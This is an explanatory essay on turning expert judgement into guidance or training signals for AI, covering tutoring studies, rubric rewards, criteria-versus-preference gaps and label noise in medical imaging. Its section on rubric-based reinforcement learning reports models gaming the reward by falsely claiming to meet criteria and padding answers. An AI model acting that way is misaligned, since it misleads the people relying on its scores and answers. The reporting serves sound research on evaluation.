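Earlier researchers interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and arrived at a three-step framework: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. They also collected real online tutoring conversations that ended in a mistake, each with the novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these conversations to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking. It typically listed more steps than the framework. One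 version had eight, including acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions, offering a corrective example and ending with encouragement.

Cho and colleagues tested the steps in two ways. In one experiment, GPT-4o used different sets of guidance to write replies to 122 conversations it had not seen. It then scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human, and the researchers averaged the three scores. Replies written with the model's own steps scored 0.246 points higher than those written with the framework from the interviews. The scores fell slightly when the researchers made the model compress its advice into three steps.

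In the other experiment, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics wrote replies to children's mistakes, most of them after reading one of the sets of guidance. The researchers compared each reply with an expert's reply to the same mistake, this time only on usefulness and caring. Novices without guidance scored 0.843 points below the experts, and those who read the interview framework scored 0.429 points below. Those who read the model's steps scored 0.088 points above the experts.

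Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi, since the experts' behaviour contained more than they had managed to say in interviews. This reading is reasonable, but the evidence for it has several weak points.

One concern is that GPT-4o wrote the steps, wrote the replies in the first experiment and marked the replies in both. Cho and colleagues checked its scores against those of Grok, a model from a different developer (xAI), and found a similar pattern. Eight experienced tutors also rated 40 of the replies, and their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71). But the agreement was weaker on usefulness (0.54), which matters more in teaching, than on caring (0.79). GPT-4o also ranked replies written with its own steps above those of the expert tutors, which could mean that the replies were better or that its scoring favours a certain kind of reply.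 The experiments did not measure whether any child learned more.

The advantage was mostly in tone. In the first experiment, replies written with the model's steps scored 0.448 points higher for caring than those written with the framework, and 0.119 higher for sounding human. The 0.170-point gain in usefulness was not statistically significant. Among the novices, only the gain in caring was significant. This is probably because the model's steps began with acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of the replies written with them opened with something like "Great job". Any tutor could have given this advice. The framework included encouragement only as one option in a long list of strategies, with no guidance on which strategy suited which error. It may have done worse because of how the interviewers wrote it up, not because the tutors had nothing more to say.

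Cho and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a college's tips for tutors of any subject, and its replies scored about as high overall as with the steps from the conversations. Replies written with the steps scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher on usefulness than those written with two sets of such tips, so GPT-4o had probably learned something about teaching mathematics from the 320 conversations. But when the researchers repeated the first experiment with two newer models from Anthropic, reading the conversations made no significant difference, although the models' steps still scored higher than the interview framework. People have written a great deal about how to tutor children, and newer models may have learned most of it. A skill that few people have written about would be a better test.

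### Passing on habits that nobody wrote down

A language model can also pass on experts' habits without anyone having to describe them. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. From late 2020 the company gave a growing number of them an assistant that suggested replies. Its developers had trained a language model on past conversations, labelled with whether the agent solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the company considered that agent a top performer.

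Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth gained 36%, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing and got slightly worse at solving problems and satisfying customers. New agents who had the assistant from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a level that others took eight to ten months to reach. These results measure real work and were not judged by a language model. For most agents, the company did not choose at random who got the assistant, but a small randomised pilot gave similar estimates.

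This is the pattern to expect if the assistant was passing on the best workers' habits, because those workers would have little to learn from it. Agents also seem to have kept some of the habits when the software failed. During failures, agents who had used the assistant for about three months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely. These estimates are noisy, because failures were rare and did not happen at random. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also compared the wording of high- and low-skilled agents on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Among agents with the assistant, similarity rose from 0.55 to 0.61. The researchers call this only suggestive, because changes in what customers ask about could also change agents' wording.

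Not all of the gain came from tacit knowledge. The assistant also gave agents links to the company's technical documents and improved their English. Its advice was at least more specific than managers' weekly coaching. Managers often just told agents to reduce their handling time. Somebody could have told them to ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, as good agents did, and that would have helped more.

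The top agents also came to follow the assistant's suggestions more often, even though this made their conversations slightly worse. If they stop working out their own replies, the company will have fewer good examples to train the next version on.

### What to ask, what to collect and when to stop

Someone about to hand a skill to a machine could proceed roughly as follows.

1. Collect cases before asking anything. Record what the expert did and, if possible, what happened afterwards. Include rare cases and some beginners' work on the same problems, because the contrast helps to show what the expert adds. Set some of the cases aside for testing.
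2. Ask about one case at a time. "Where are you looking?" and "What would have changed your mind?" are easier to answer than "How do you do it?" A wrong answer from a beginner or a program is a good prompt, because the expert can say where it went wrong.
3. Get another person or a language model to study the cases and propose rules, then ask the expert to correct them. Do not limit the number of rules in advance.
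4. Test the rules on the cases set aside, by giving them to people who lack the skill. Compare these people with others who get no rules, and with others who get only general advice. Score the results by outcomes where there are any, and otherwise get experts to score them without knowing who had which advice.
5. Stop asking when new rules no longer improve the results on fresh cases, and look at the errors that are left. If the expert gets these cases right but can only say that they look right, further questions are unlikely to help, and the expert's time is better spent labelling examples. If experts disagree with one another about them, find out why before training a machine on anybody's answers.

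Written criteria usually miss a share of expert judgement, which researchers can measure. How much the resulting errors matter depends on the job, and a tutor's employer may tolerate more of them than a hatchery would.

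## Writing the judgement down as criteria, and measuring what they miss

Criteria that help a beginner can also help train an AI model. If a language model can score an answer against a written list of criteria, called a rubric, engineers can use that score as the training signal. In 2025 and 2026, many researchers used rubrics to train models on tasks such as giving medical advice, where no program can determine whether an answer is right.

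### From a list to a score

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might write three criteria and weight them by importance: the answer tells the patient to call an ambulance (5 points), explains what the pain might be (3) and avoids jargon (2). A language model acting as the judge reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets. An answer that explains the possible causes in plain words but leaves out the ambulance gets 5 points out of 10, or 0.5. Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, give the general rule:

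R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. The chatbot writes several answers to the same question, the judge scores them, and the scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The doctor has to say what a good answer would contain but doesn't have to write one.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that training against an automatic check, such as a known correct answer, amounts to training against a rubric with one criterion and a program as the judge. Rubrics can still be useful where such a check exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes mathematics rubrics that take off points for faulty steps, which a check of only the final answer would miss.

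Developers can also write general principles, often called a constitution, and have the judge apply them to every answer. This saves writing a rubric for each question, but it leaves more to the judge's interpretation.

### Higher scores, worse answers

Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including answers that exploit the judge's mistakes. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation the question asked for. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of the questions, so the rubric score could no longer be used to distinguish good answers from bad ones on those questions.

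A better judge makes fewer such mistakes, but it can't take off points for a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on a model trained with a strong judge to answer medical questions. Three leading language models then compared its answers with those it had given before training. They preferred the new answers on 85.8% of the questions when they judged by the rubric, but the earlier answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

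*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) suggests how this happens. After training on clinical consultations, a model's coverage score rose by 5 points, while its appropriateness score fell by 28, to less than half its starting value. When a rubric simply adds up points, an extra paragraph may earn some and rarely loses any. In one answer, the advice to seek emergency care appeared only after two thousand characters. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, also found that scores for some aspects of quality within the rubric steadily fell as the total rose.

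The judges in the medical comparisons were language models, not doctors, so the comparisons show a conflict between the rubric and the models' overall opinion of an answer. Doctors' ratings would be better evidence. Still, the conflict doesn't seem to come from one odd judge. In the consultation study, models from two different families both preferred the untrained version when they had no rubric. One preferred it in about two-thirds of pairs, and the other in nearly all.

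Researchers have proposed several remedies. Yang and colleagues drop some of the criteria at random at each step, so that the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric before training starts. Xia and colleagues use overall preferences to find aspects of quality that the rubric misses, and add them to it. This last method works only to the extent that somebody can put those aspects into words once they are found.

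### Learning from choices people have already made

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's judgement written criteria can capture. They collected 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts from seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements were choices that people had already made for their own reasons, such as which papers a conference accepted, which press releases newspapers followed up and which jokes got upvotes. The researchers used these judgements to build 42 tasks, each of which was to predict from a text how people had judged it.

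Spangher and colleagues compared three predictors. The simplest used only programs that measure features of the text, such as its paragraph divisions, or that run it if it is code. The second added written criteria. Google's Gemma 4, a language model with 31 billion parameters, read each text and marked every criterion as met, half met, not met or not applicable, and another model learned how much weight to give each mark. The third, which they call the full model, was a smaller language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trained directly on the texts and people's choices.

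The articulability gap is how much better the full model predicts people's choices than the programs and criteria do together. To make the comparison fair, Spangher and colleagues searched hard for good criteria. They started with 53,413 criteria that people had published in rubrics, professional guidance and the rules of online communities. They also showed language models texts that people had liked and disliked, and asked the models what distinguished the two groups, much as Cho and colleagues did with tutors' replies.

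They scored the predictors by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of liked texts a predictor correctly labels as liked against the share of other texts it wrongly labels as liked, as the cut-off for "liked" moves. The AUC is the chance that the predictor scores a randomly chosen liked text above a randomly chosen other text. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

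### Stories on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, people write stories in reply to posted ideas, and readers vote on them. Spangher and colleagues counted a story as liked if its score reached 10. Liked stories were about 30% longer than the others, so the researchers matched the two groups for length. The most useful criteria included whether the prose can be read aloud without stumbling and whether small tensions make the reader want to continue.

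On 7,008 stories that the full model had not seen in training, the programs alone reached an AUC of 0.609. Adding the criteria raised it to 0.665, and the full model reached 0.792. Since guessing gives 0.5, the share of the predictable signal that the criteria captured was

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57%

The full model was also better than the criteria at picking a liked story. For 523 prompts that had both liked and other stories, its top choice was a liked story 72.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the criteria and 54.2% expected from picking at random.

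### Criteria that nobody had found yet

The 57% could be too low if the search missed some good criteria. Spangher and colleagues estimated what it had missed with a method that ecologists use to count species they have never seen. If most of the butterflies in today's net belong to species already in the collection, few common species are left to find. In the last round of the search for story criteria, 36.7% of the proposals were new. The search had raised the AUC by 0.015, so they estimated that more searching would add at most

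0.015 × 0.367 / (1 − 0.367) ≈ 0.009

The estimate assumes that a search tends to find the most valuable criteria first. They tested it by cutting seven searches short at different points and comparing the estimate with what the remaining rounds added. It held at 18 of 30 cut-off points, including 13 of the 16 from the third round onwards.

The estimate did worse on a harder test, in which Spangher and colleagues added criteria found by three other published methods to their own. The AUC for stories rose from 0.665 to 0.703, about four times the gain that their estimate allowed. The other methods beat the estimate on ten of the thirteen tasks where they could make this comparison. They therefore also report a higher ceiling for the story criteria, 0.712, which would put the share captured at about 73%. No specialist wrote criteria for the study, so even this figure applies only to automatic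 search, and an experienced fiction editor might have thought of something that the programs did not.

### Clues that have nothing to do with quality

The gap could also be too wide because the full model uses shortcuts, which are features that predict the labels in the training data but are not what the labels are about. On Reddit, people who post popular jokes sometimes add a note thanking readers for an award, and a model could use the note to predict popularity without judging the joke. Spangher and colleagues deleted such notes. They also withdrew a patent task because nearly every case in one of its two groups included a passage that the examiner had cited, while no case in the other group did.

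To check that their tests could catch shortcuts, they planted one by adding a footnote mark to 55% of the liked jokes and 15% of the others. The tests found it. They then listed 70 shortcuts for the stories, such as how many short paragraphs a story has, and subtracted what these could explain from the full model's scores. The AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.737, which reduced its lead over the highest ceiling for the criteria, 0.712, from 0.080 to 0.025.

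On other tasks the subtraction reduced the full model's lead more. Of the thirteen tasks that Spangher and colleagues treated this way, the full model stayed ahead of the criteria on only three. They argue that the other ten results are weak evidence about the gap either way, because subtraction also removes real quality that coincides with a shortcut, as when the longer of two stories is also the better one. This is a fair point, but the gaps on those ten tasks are still less certain than the headline figures suggest.

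Upvotes are also an imperfect record of taste. A predictor given only a story's posting time and position in the thread scored 0.829, higher than the full model scored from the story's text. Readers see early replies first and vote on them more. When Spangher and colleagues compared stories from similar positions in the thread, the gap shrank by about 30%.

### Which fields have the widest gaps

Spangher and colleagues could train a full model for 28 of the tasks. Criteria missed the most in fiction and academic peer review, between 34% and 39% of the predictable signal. In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, criteria captured at least 85% of the signal, though individual tasks varied a good deal. The table gives the AUC for seven tasks.

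| What the predictors had to guess | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Share captured by criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the asker accepted an answer about programming | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Whether a US agency responded to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Whether a BBC headline made the most-read list | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% |
| Whether a joke got many upvotes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
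| Whether an answer about mathematics got many upvotes | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Whether a research paper got many citations | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Whether a Reddit story got many upvotes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

In mathematics, programs that checked an answer's formulas and proofs barely predicted which answer the asker would accept, with an AUC of 0.55 at best, where 0.5 is chance. Written criteria such as "brief, inevitable, clear argument" did better, because people were not choosing on correctness alone.

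The researchers had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words, and the result surprised them. Programs did badly, but written criteria captured about 85% of the predictable signal in joke upvotes. Two of the strongest criteria were whether people would want to share the joke and whether it misleads the listener before a reveal. The result applies only to jokes of at least 200 characters, because the researchers left out shorter ones, which made up nearly nine in ten. One-liners may well be harder to explain. The result also concerns predicting upvotes, which is a different skill from writing jokes.

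The gap tended to be wider where more people took part in the judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks. In academic research, criteria captured 64% of what could be predicted about prizes, which a small committee awards, and 58% for citations, which come from the whole field. Spangher and colleagues connect this with Collins's collective tacit knowledge. The idea fits, but what they recorded about who decides, and how, accounts for only about 15% of the variation between tasks. Small committees are also hard for any model to predict. On one annual list of the best very short stories, there was no gap, but the full model hardly did better than guessing.

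### Whether the gap is tacit knowledge

Spangher and colleagues say they have not shown that the gap is tacit knowledge as a person holds it. They tested other explanations, such as badly worded criteria or a poor way of combining them, and found that none accounted for the whole gap. They chose the neutral word "gap" for what was left unexplained. They also did not separate Collins's somatic and collective kinds of tacit knowledge.

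One of their experiments suggests that much of it can be put into words. They had a language model describe each story in 60 words, without knowing which stories readers had liked, and trained a new predictor on the descriptions alone. It recovered 77% of the full model's advantage over the criteria. The descriptions mostly reported the story's events and tone, without praise. So most of what readers responded to could be described one story at a time, but the search could not produce a general statement of what to look for.

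Two people read the texts with the widest gaps, and their observations partly explain the gaps. They often noticed clear writing or a twist at the end, and in some texts a fresh idea. A judge that reads one story at a time cannot easily tell whether an idea is fresh, but the full model had trained on tens of thousands of stories from the same forum.

### Whether stressing the criteria drives out the rest

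If criteria miss part of what people value, training a model to satisfy them might remove that part from its output. To look for this effect, Spangher and colleagues had language models write new stories, jokes and answers about mathematics, mixed in some written by people, and ranked the same pool with the criteria and with the full model. For one prompt about a necromancer, the criteria ranked first a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue. The full model ranked a first-person account with no dialogue higher. Over thousands of stories, the criteria favoured escalation and payoff, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext and voice.

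The researchers report that the full model's favourites ranked higher under the criteria than the criteria's favourites ranked under the full model. They conclude that selecting on written criteria loses unwritten preferences, while selecting with the full model does not lose the written ones. The difference is small. On average, the full model's favourite stood at the 71st percentile of the criteria's ranking, and the criteria's favourite at the 69th percentile of the full model's. For mathematics the order was reversed. The criteria also chose a human-written story more often than the full model did, which would be surprising if they led away from human taste. The researchers left reinforcement learning for later work, so no model was trained on either signal.

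The medical experiments are better evidence that training on criteria can sacrifice what the criteria leave out, because the models were actually trained and their answers got worse. But what the criteria left out was not necessarily tacit, since any doctor could add "put the urgent advice first" to a rubric.

### What a stronger scoring model would change

How well written criteria work depends on who applies them. In the story task, Spangher and colleagues gave the same 45 criteria to five different judges. The AUC was 0.619 with the weakest judge, barely above the 0.612 that the programs reached alone, and 0.660 with the strongest. On two other tasks, pooling the scores of seven judges raised the AUC by at most 0.005. From results like these, they estimate that an ideal judge would add no more than 0.031 on any task, too little to close the gap for stories.

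The choice of judges gives reason to doubt that estimate. All of them were models with downloadable weights and at most 70 billion parameters. The researchers used a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, to study the texts and suggest criteria, but not to score them. They also left out models that reason before they answer, because the scoring method reads a one-word mark for each criterion. A judge that could think about a story before marking it, or compare it with others, might make better use of the same words.

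A stronger judge also brings knowledge that isn't in the criteria. When Spangher and colleagues asked their usual judge whether a paper would be highly cited, without giving it criteria, it reached an AUC of 0.835. Combining its answer with the criteria raised this to 0.868, and the full model scored 0.884 on the same papers. The researchers don't count the judge's answer as putting the judgement into words, because a yes or no gives no reasons and the judge may have memorised which papers became famous. On stories, asking the judge directly did worse than using the criteria.

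A short criterion such as "people would want to share this" may therefore be enough for a judge that already knows what people share, but useless to one that does not. With better judges, shorter rubrics will probably work on more tasks. But the judge will then supply part of the standard, and the rubric's author will not be able to read that part in the rubric.

Someone with a record of past choices can measure the gap for their own task before deciding how to teach it, but the record has to be long. When Spangher and colleagues trained the full model on 6,000 stories, its AUC averaged 0.714, about what the best criteria could reach. Training it on 24,000 raised the AUC to 0.787. They recommend relying on rubrics where the gap is small, and keeping people involved where it is large and training cannot close it. An editor with a few hundred past decisions would probably do better to start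 with a rubric.

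## Teaching a perceptual judgement from labelled examples

When written criteria miss too much, the teacher can leave them out and supply only labelled pictures, though a great many are needed.

### From a labelled picture to a skill

Early in its training, a network might estimate a 30% chance that a mole in a photograph is melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Suppose the label says that it is melanoma. The training procedure measures the error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. Here the error is −ln 0.30 ≈ 1.20, and an estimate of 31% would have reduced it to 1.17. For every weight, the procedure calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would reduce the error, moves the weight a little in that direction, and goes on to the next picture. Any feature that reduces the error over many pictures gains influence on the answer,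 whether or not dermatologists have a word for it.

A network with enough weights can also reduce its error by memorising the pictures. At Google, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks with 22 million weights on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye (*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, 2017). To guard against memorisation, they kept some of the labelled photographs out of training and stopped training when the results on those no longer improved.

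Engineers often save effort by starting with a network already trained to sort everyday photographs, replacing its last layer, and training it further on medical pictures. They can also build in knowledge they already have. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, flipped every photograph of a right eye so that it looked like a left eye. This meant the network didn't have to learn from examples that left and right eyes are roughly mirror images.

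The training pictures have to cover every kind of case that matters. *Digital Dermatology* (2026), a review of AI in skin medicine, recommends including as many subtypes of melanoma as possible, such as melanomas on the hands and feet and melanomas without pigment. A network trained only on dark melanomas has little basis for classifying a pale one as dangerous.

### When a learner can beat its teachers

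Whether a learner can be more accurate than its labels depends on the kind of mistakes the labellers make. If people sort photographs into dogs and wolves and get 80% of them right, a model trained on their labels could get more than 80% right, depending on which mistakes they made.

If their mistakes fall at random, every photograph has a 20% chance of carrying the wrong label. A rule disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round. If η is the labellers' error rate and R is the rule's, the rate of disagreement is

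(1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + R(1 − 2η)

When a random 20% of the labels are wrong (η = 0.2), a rule with error rate R disagrees with a fraction 0.2 + 0.6R of them. The true rule disagrees with 20% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong about one photograph in ten disagrees with 26%. So a learner that looks for the rule with the fewest disagreements will find the true one, or something very close to it, if it has enough examples and can represent that rule. Angluin and Laird published this result in 1988, and *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives the proof. The result holds for any rate of random label errors below a half.

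Suppose the labellers always call huskies wolves but label everything else correctly, and huskies make up 20% of the photographs. Huskies look alike, so the learner can learn this mistake as easily as it learns anything else, and then it matches every label.

| Labellers' mistakes | Labellers right | Learner agrees with the labels | Learner right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, on 20% of photographs | 80% | 80% | 100% |
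| Always on huskies, 20% of photographs | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Although the two groups of labellers are equally accurate, an engineer who checked each learner against labels from its own group would prefer the one that is wrong about huskies. Testing on held-out examples does not help if the same people labelled them, because the whole dataset then contains the same systematic errors, as *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) points out.

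The total share of wrong labels therefore matters less than whether labellers get some recognisable kind of picture wrong more often than right. If they called only 30% of huskies wolves, the learner could still learn that huskies are dogs. The worst case is someone who wants to mislead the learner and can alter both pictures and labels. Diochnos shows that once this person controls about 9% of the examples, no learner can guarantee an error rate below 10%.

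The learner still needs more examples when some labels are randomly wrong. In the guarantee that Diochnos proves, the number of examples grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the fraction of wrong labels. Raising η from 20% to 40% multiplies that number by nine, and at 50% the labels carry no information.

*Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) tested how wrong labels affect a small network learning to read handwritten digits. After training on 50,000 correctly labelled images, the network misread 1.01% of new ones. When the researchers changed half of the labels to a wrong digit picked at random, the error rate rose only to 2.29%. With 80% of the labels wrong, it was 8.23%. Even then, the correct label was still the most common one for images of each digit, at 20% against about 9% for each wrong label.

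People make more mistakes on hard pictures than on easy ones, so their errors aren't random, and this can help the learner. Ahfock and McLachlan (2021), in *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification*, found that if difficulty is the only source of error, several sets of imperfect labels can train a simple classifier better than a single, perfectly correct set. When two people out of five label a dog as a wolf, their disagreement shows that the picture is hard to classify, which the correct label alone would not show.

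### Votes and individual doctors

Teachers often try to reduce labelling errors by taking a majority vote. If three labellers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, because all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If they all make the same mistakes, such as calling the same huskies wolves, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as one labeller.

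If pictures are plentiful, it is better to label three times as many of them once each than to take a vote of three labels on each picture, even when the labellers' mistakes are independent. Voting that reduces the error rate from 20% to 10.4% reduces the number of pictures needed by a factor of only about 1.7, according to the formula in Diochnos's guarantee, but it takes three times as many labels per picture. It is better to save the votes for the test set.

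Labels range from mostly correct to very unreliable. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites an estimate that about 5% of the labels in real datasets are wrong. In the data that Guan and colleagues used, eye doctors graded photographs for damage from diabetes on a five-point scale. Two doctors gave the same photograph the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who regraded a photograph later repeated the first grade 70.7% of the time. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from each doctor's own inconsistency, and the rest suggests lasting differences between doctors in skill or in where they draw the lines between grades.

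Guan and colleagues made use of those differences by training a network to predict separately what each of 31 doctors would say about a photograph, then learning how much weight to give each prediction. This worked better than training on the doctors' average opinion. They scored the results against the verdicts of three retinal specialists who discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. But no weighting will correct a mistake that every doctor makes, and a committee from the same profession may not notice it. The same applies when a weaker AI model supplies the labels.

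### Labels from later outcomes

One way to avoid mistakes that experts share is to take the labels from later results instead of the experts' judgements. A biopsy can show that a mole was cancerous even if every dermatologist who saw it thought it harmless. A system trained on biopsy results can therefore learn signs of cancer that dermatologists overlook.

Poplin and colleagues trained a network to predict from one photograph of the retina whether a patient would have a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, within five years. No doctor had judged the photographs for heart risk. The network's AUC was 0.70, and a standard European risk calculator scored 0.72 on the same kind of patients. Calculators of this type use facts such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol.

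The heart network may mostly have been detecting age, since patients' ages alone gave an AUC of 0.66 and the Google networks could estimate age from the retina to within 3.3 years on average. The heart network's AUC also has a wide margin of error, from 0.65 to 0.74, because only 631 of about 60,000 patients had an event in the five years, and only 150 of those were in the test group.

Outcome labels are usually scarce and slow to arrive. Human judgement can also affect which cases get labels, since doctors mainly biopsy moles that already look suspicious to them. If a cancerous mole looks harmless to everyone, it may never get a biopsy or become a training example.

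The image may also show no sign of the outcome. Someone can test positive for COVID-19 and have a chest X-ray that looks normal. The network still has to produce an answer for that X-ray, and it can reduce its error only by finding something else that correlates with a positive test.

### Telling men's eyes from women's

Poplin and colleagues also trained networks to predict facts from the patients' records, including sex. Doctors had no reason to think that a photograph of the retina showed this. The AUC was 0.97 for 12,026 British volunteers and again for 999 American patients, most of them diabetic. Shown one man's photograph and one woman's, the network would therefore tell which was which about 97% of the time. (Some later papers quote this as 97% accuracy on single photographs, which is a harder test.)

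Delavari and colleagues gave the same kind of test to people. They showed pairs of retinal photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had never worked with such pictures. The ophthalmologists picked out the man's 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, and neither score differs reliably from guessing. The experts could not have explained this skill, demonstrated it or marked anyone's answers by eye. The network could still learn it because the records supplied the correct answers.

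It was harder to establish which features the network used. Poplin and colleagues produced heat maps, which colour the regions that most affect a network's answer. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But a heat map doesn't show which feature the network uses within a region. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) stress this limit in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy*, a later study of diabetic eyes.

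In the 2023 study, the group therefore treated such pictures only as a source of guesses. They trained their own network and had it alter photographs until it judged them more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and the optic disc faded in the "female" versions. From these pictures and the heat maps, they wrote down 14 measurable guesses. Nine held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those held up on another 400. In men, the blood vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more junctions, and covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

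These differences are real but small. In the final test, men's eyes had 349 vessel junctions on average and women's had 333, but individual eyes typically differed from the average for their sex by more than 50. Nobody would notice the difference between the sexes in ordinary work.

The researchers then taught the differences to the ophthalmologists in about 15 minutes, with a short presentation and 50 practice pairs. The ophthalmologists' score on new pairs rose to 65.9%, and the people without experience reached 66.2%. Delavari and colleagues compare this with chick-sexing, where finding the feature was also harder than learning to use it.

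Because the test used pairs, the human scores can be compared with the networks' AUCs. After training, people did about as well as the small network that the explanation came from, which scored 0.66 on one set of photographs and 0.73 on another. Google's network scored far higher, at 0.97. It had learned from 1.8 million photographs, compared with about 3,300 for the small one, and presumably found cues that the small one missed. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) reports an AUC of 0.78 in young adults from the colour of the retina, the shape of the optic disc and the position of an artery combined. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (March 2026) still calls the features behind the AI predictions elusive. People can now describe part of this skill, but most of it remains unexplained.

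### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A network can learn a shortcut even when every label is correct. Many of the known cases come from medicine, where images carry traces of where they were taken and which machine took them.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospitals, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, then tested it on X-rays from Indiana.

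| X-rays in the test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did better on the two hospitals' X-rays combined than on either hospital's alone because the hospitals had very different patients. Radiologists had reported pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's, so Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia but only 20% of those without. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, would score 0.861. A network can easily tell the hospitals apart. One that Zech and colleagues trained to name the source hospital was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two, and heat maps pointed to clues such as the marker for the patient's left side.

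They confirmed the suspicion with an experiment that used sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and controlled how many had pneumonia. When the disease was equally common at both, the network did as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the two hospitals. When it was about ten times as common at one of them, the network scored higher on those hospitals' X-rays but not on Indiana's. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. Even without them, the weakness of the 0.931 is clear, because the network scored much lower on each hospital separately.

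COVID-19 was a more extreme case, because many research groups took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected people from another. A network could then separate the two groups by recognising the source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this kind, combining 408 positive X-rays, mostly from the figures of scientific papers and from websites, with more than 100,000 negative ones from the NIH. Networks trained on it did well on held-back X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays, where both groups came from a single region, also did much worse on X-rays from elsewhere.

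DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cause in several ways. Heat maps highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the images, and the images' edges. A second kind of network, trained to make negative X-rays look positive, clouded the lungs as COVID-19 does, but it also added and removed markers. Finally, the researchers moved a marker by hand from a positive X-ray to a negative one. This raised the original network's estimate of the odds of COVID-19 more than swapping other patches of the same size did. This is stronger evidence than a heat map because it shows that the marker changes the answer.

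A test at another hospital will not catch every shortcut. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative X-rays in both of DeGrave's datasets, so a network that used position would keep part of its score when tested on the other dataset. The same could happen with sex, which a network can read from a chest X-ray, if one sex had more infections in both datasets. Some shortcuts aren't visible objects. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found that an X-ray's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can be enough to serve as a shortcut.

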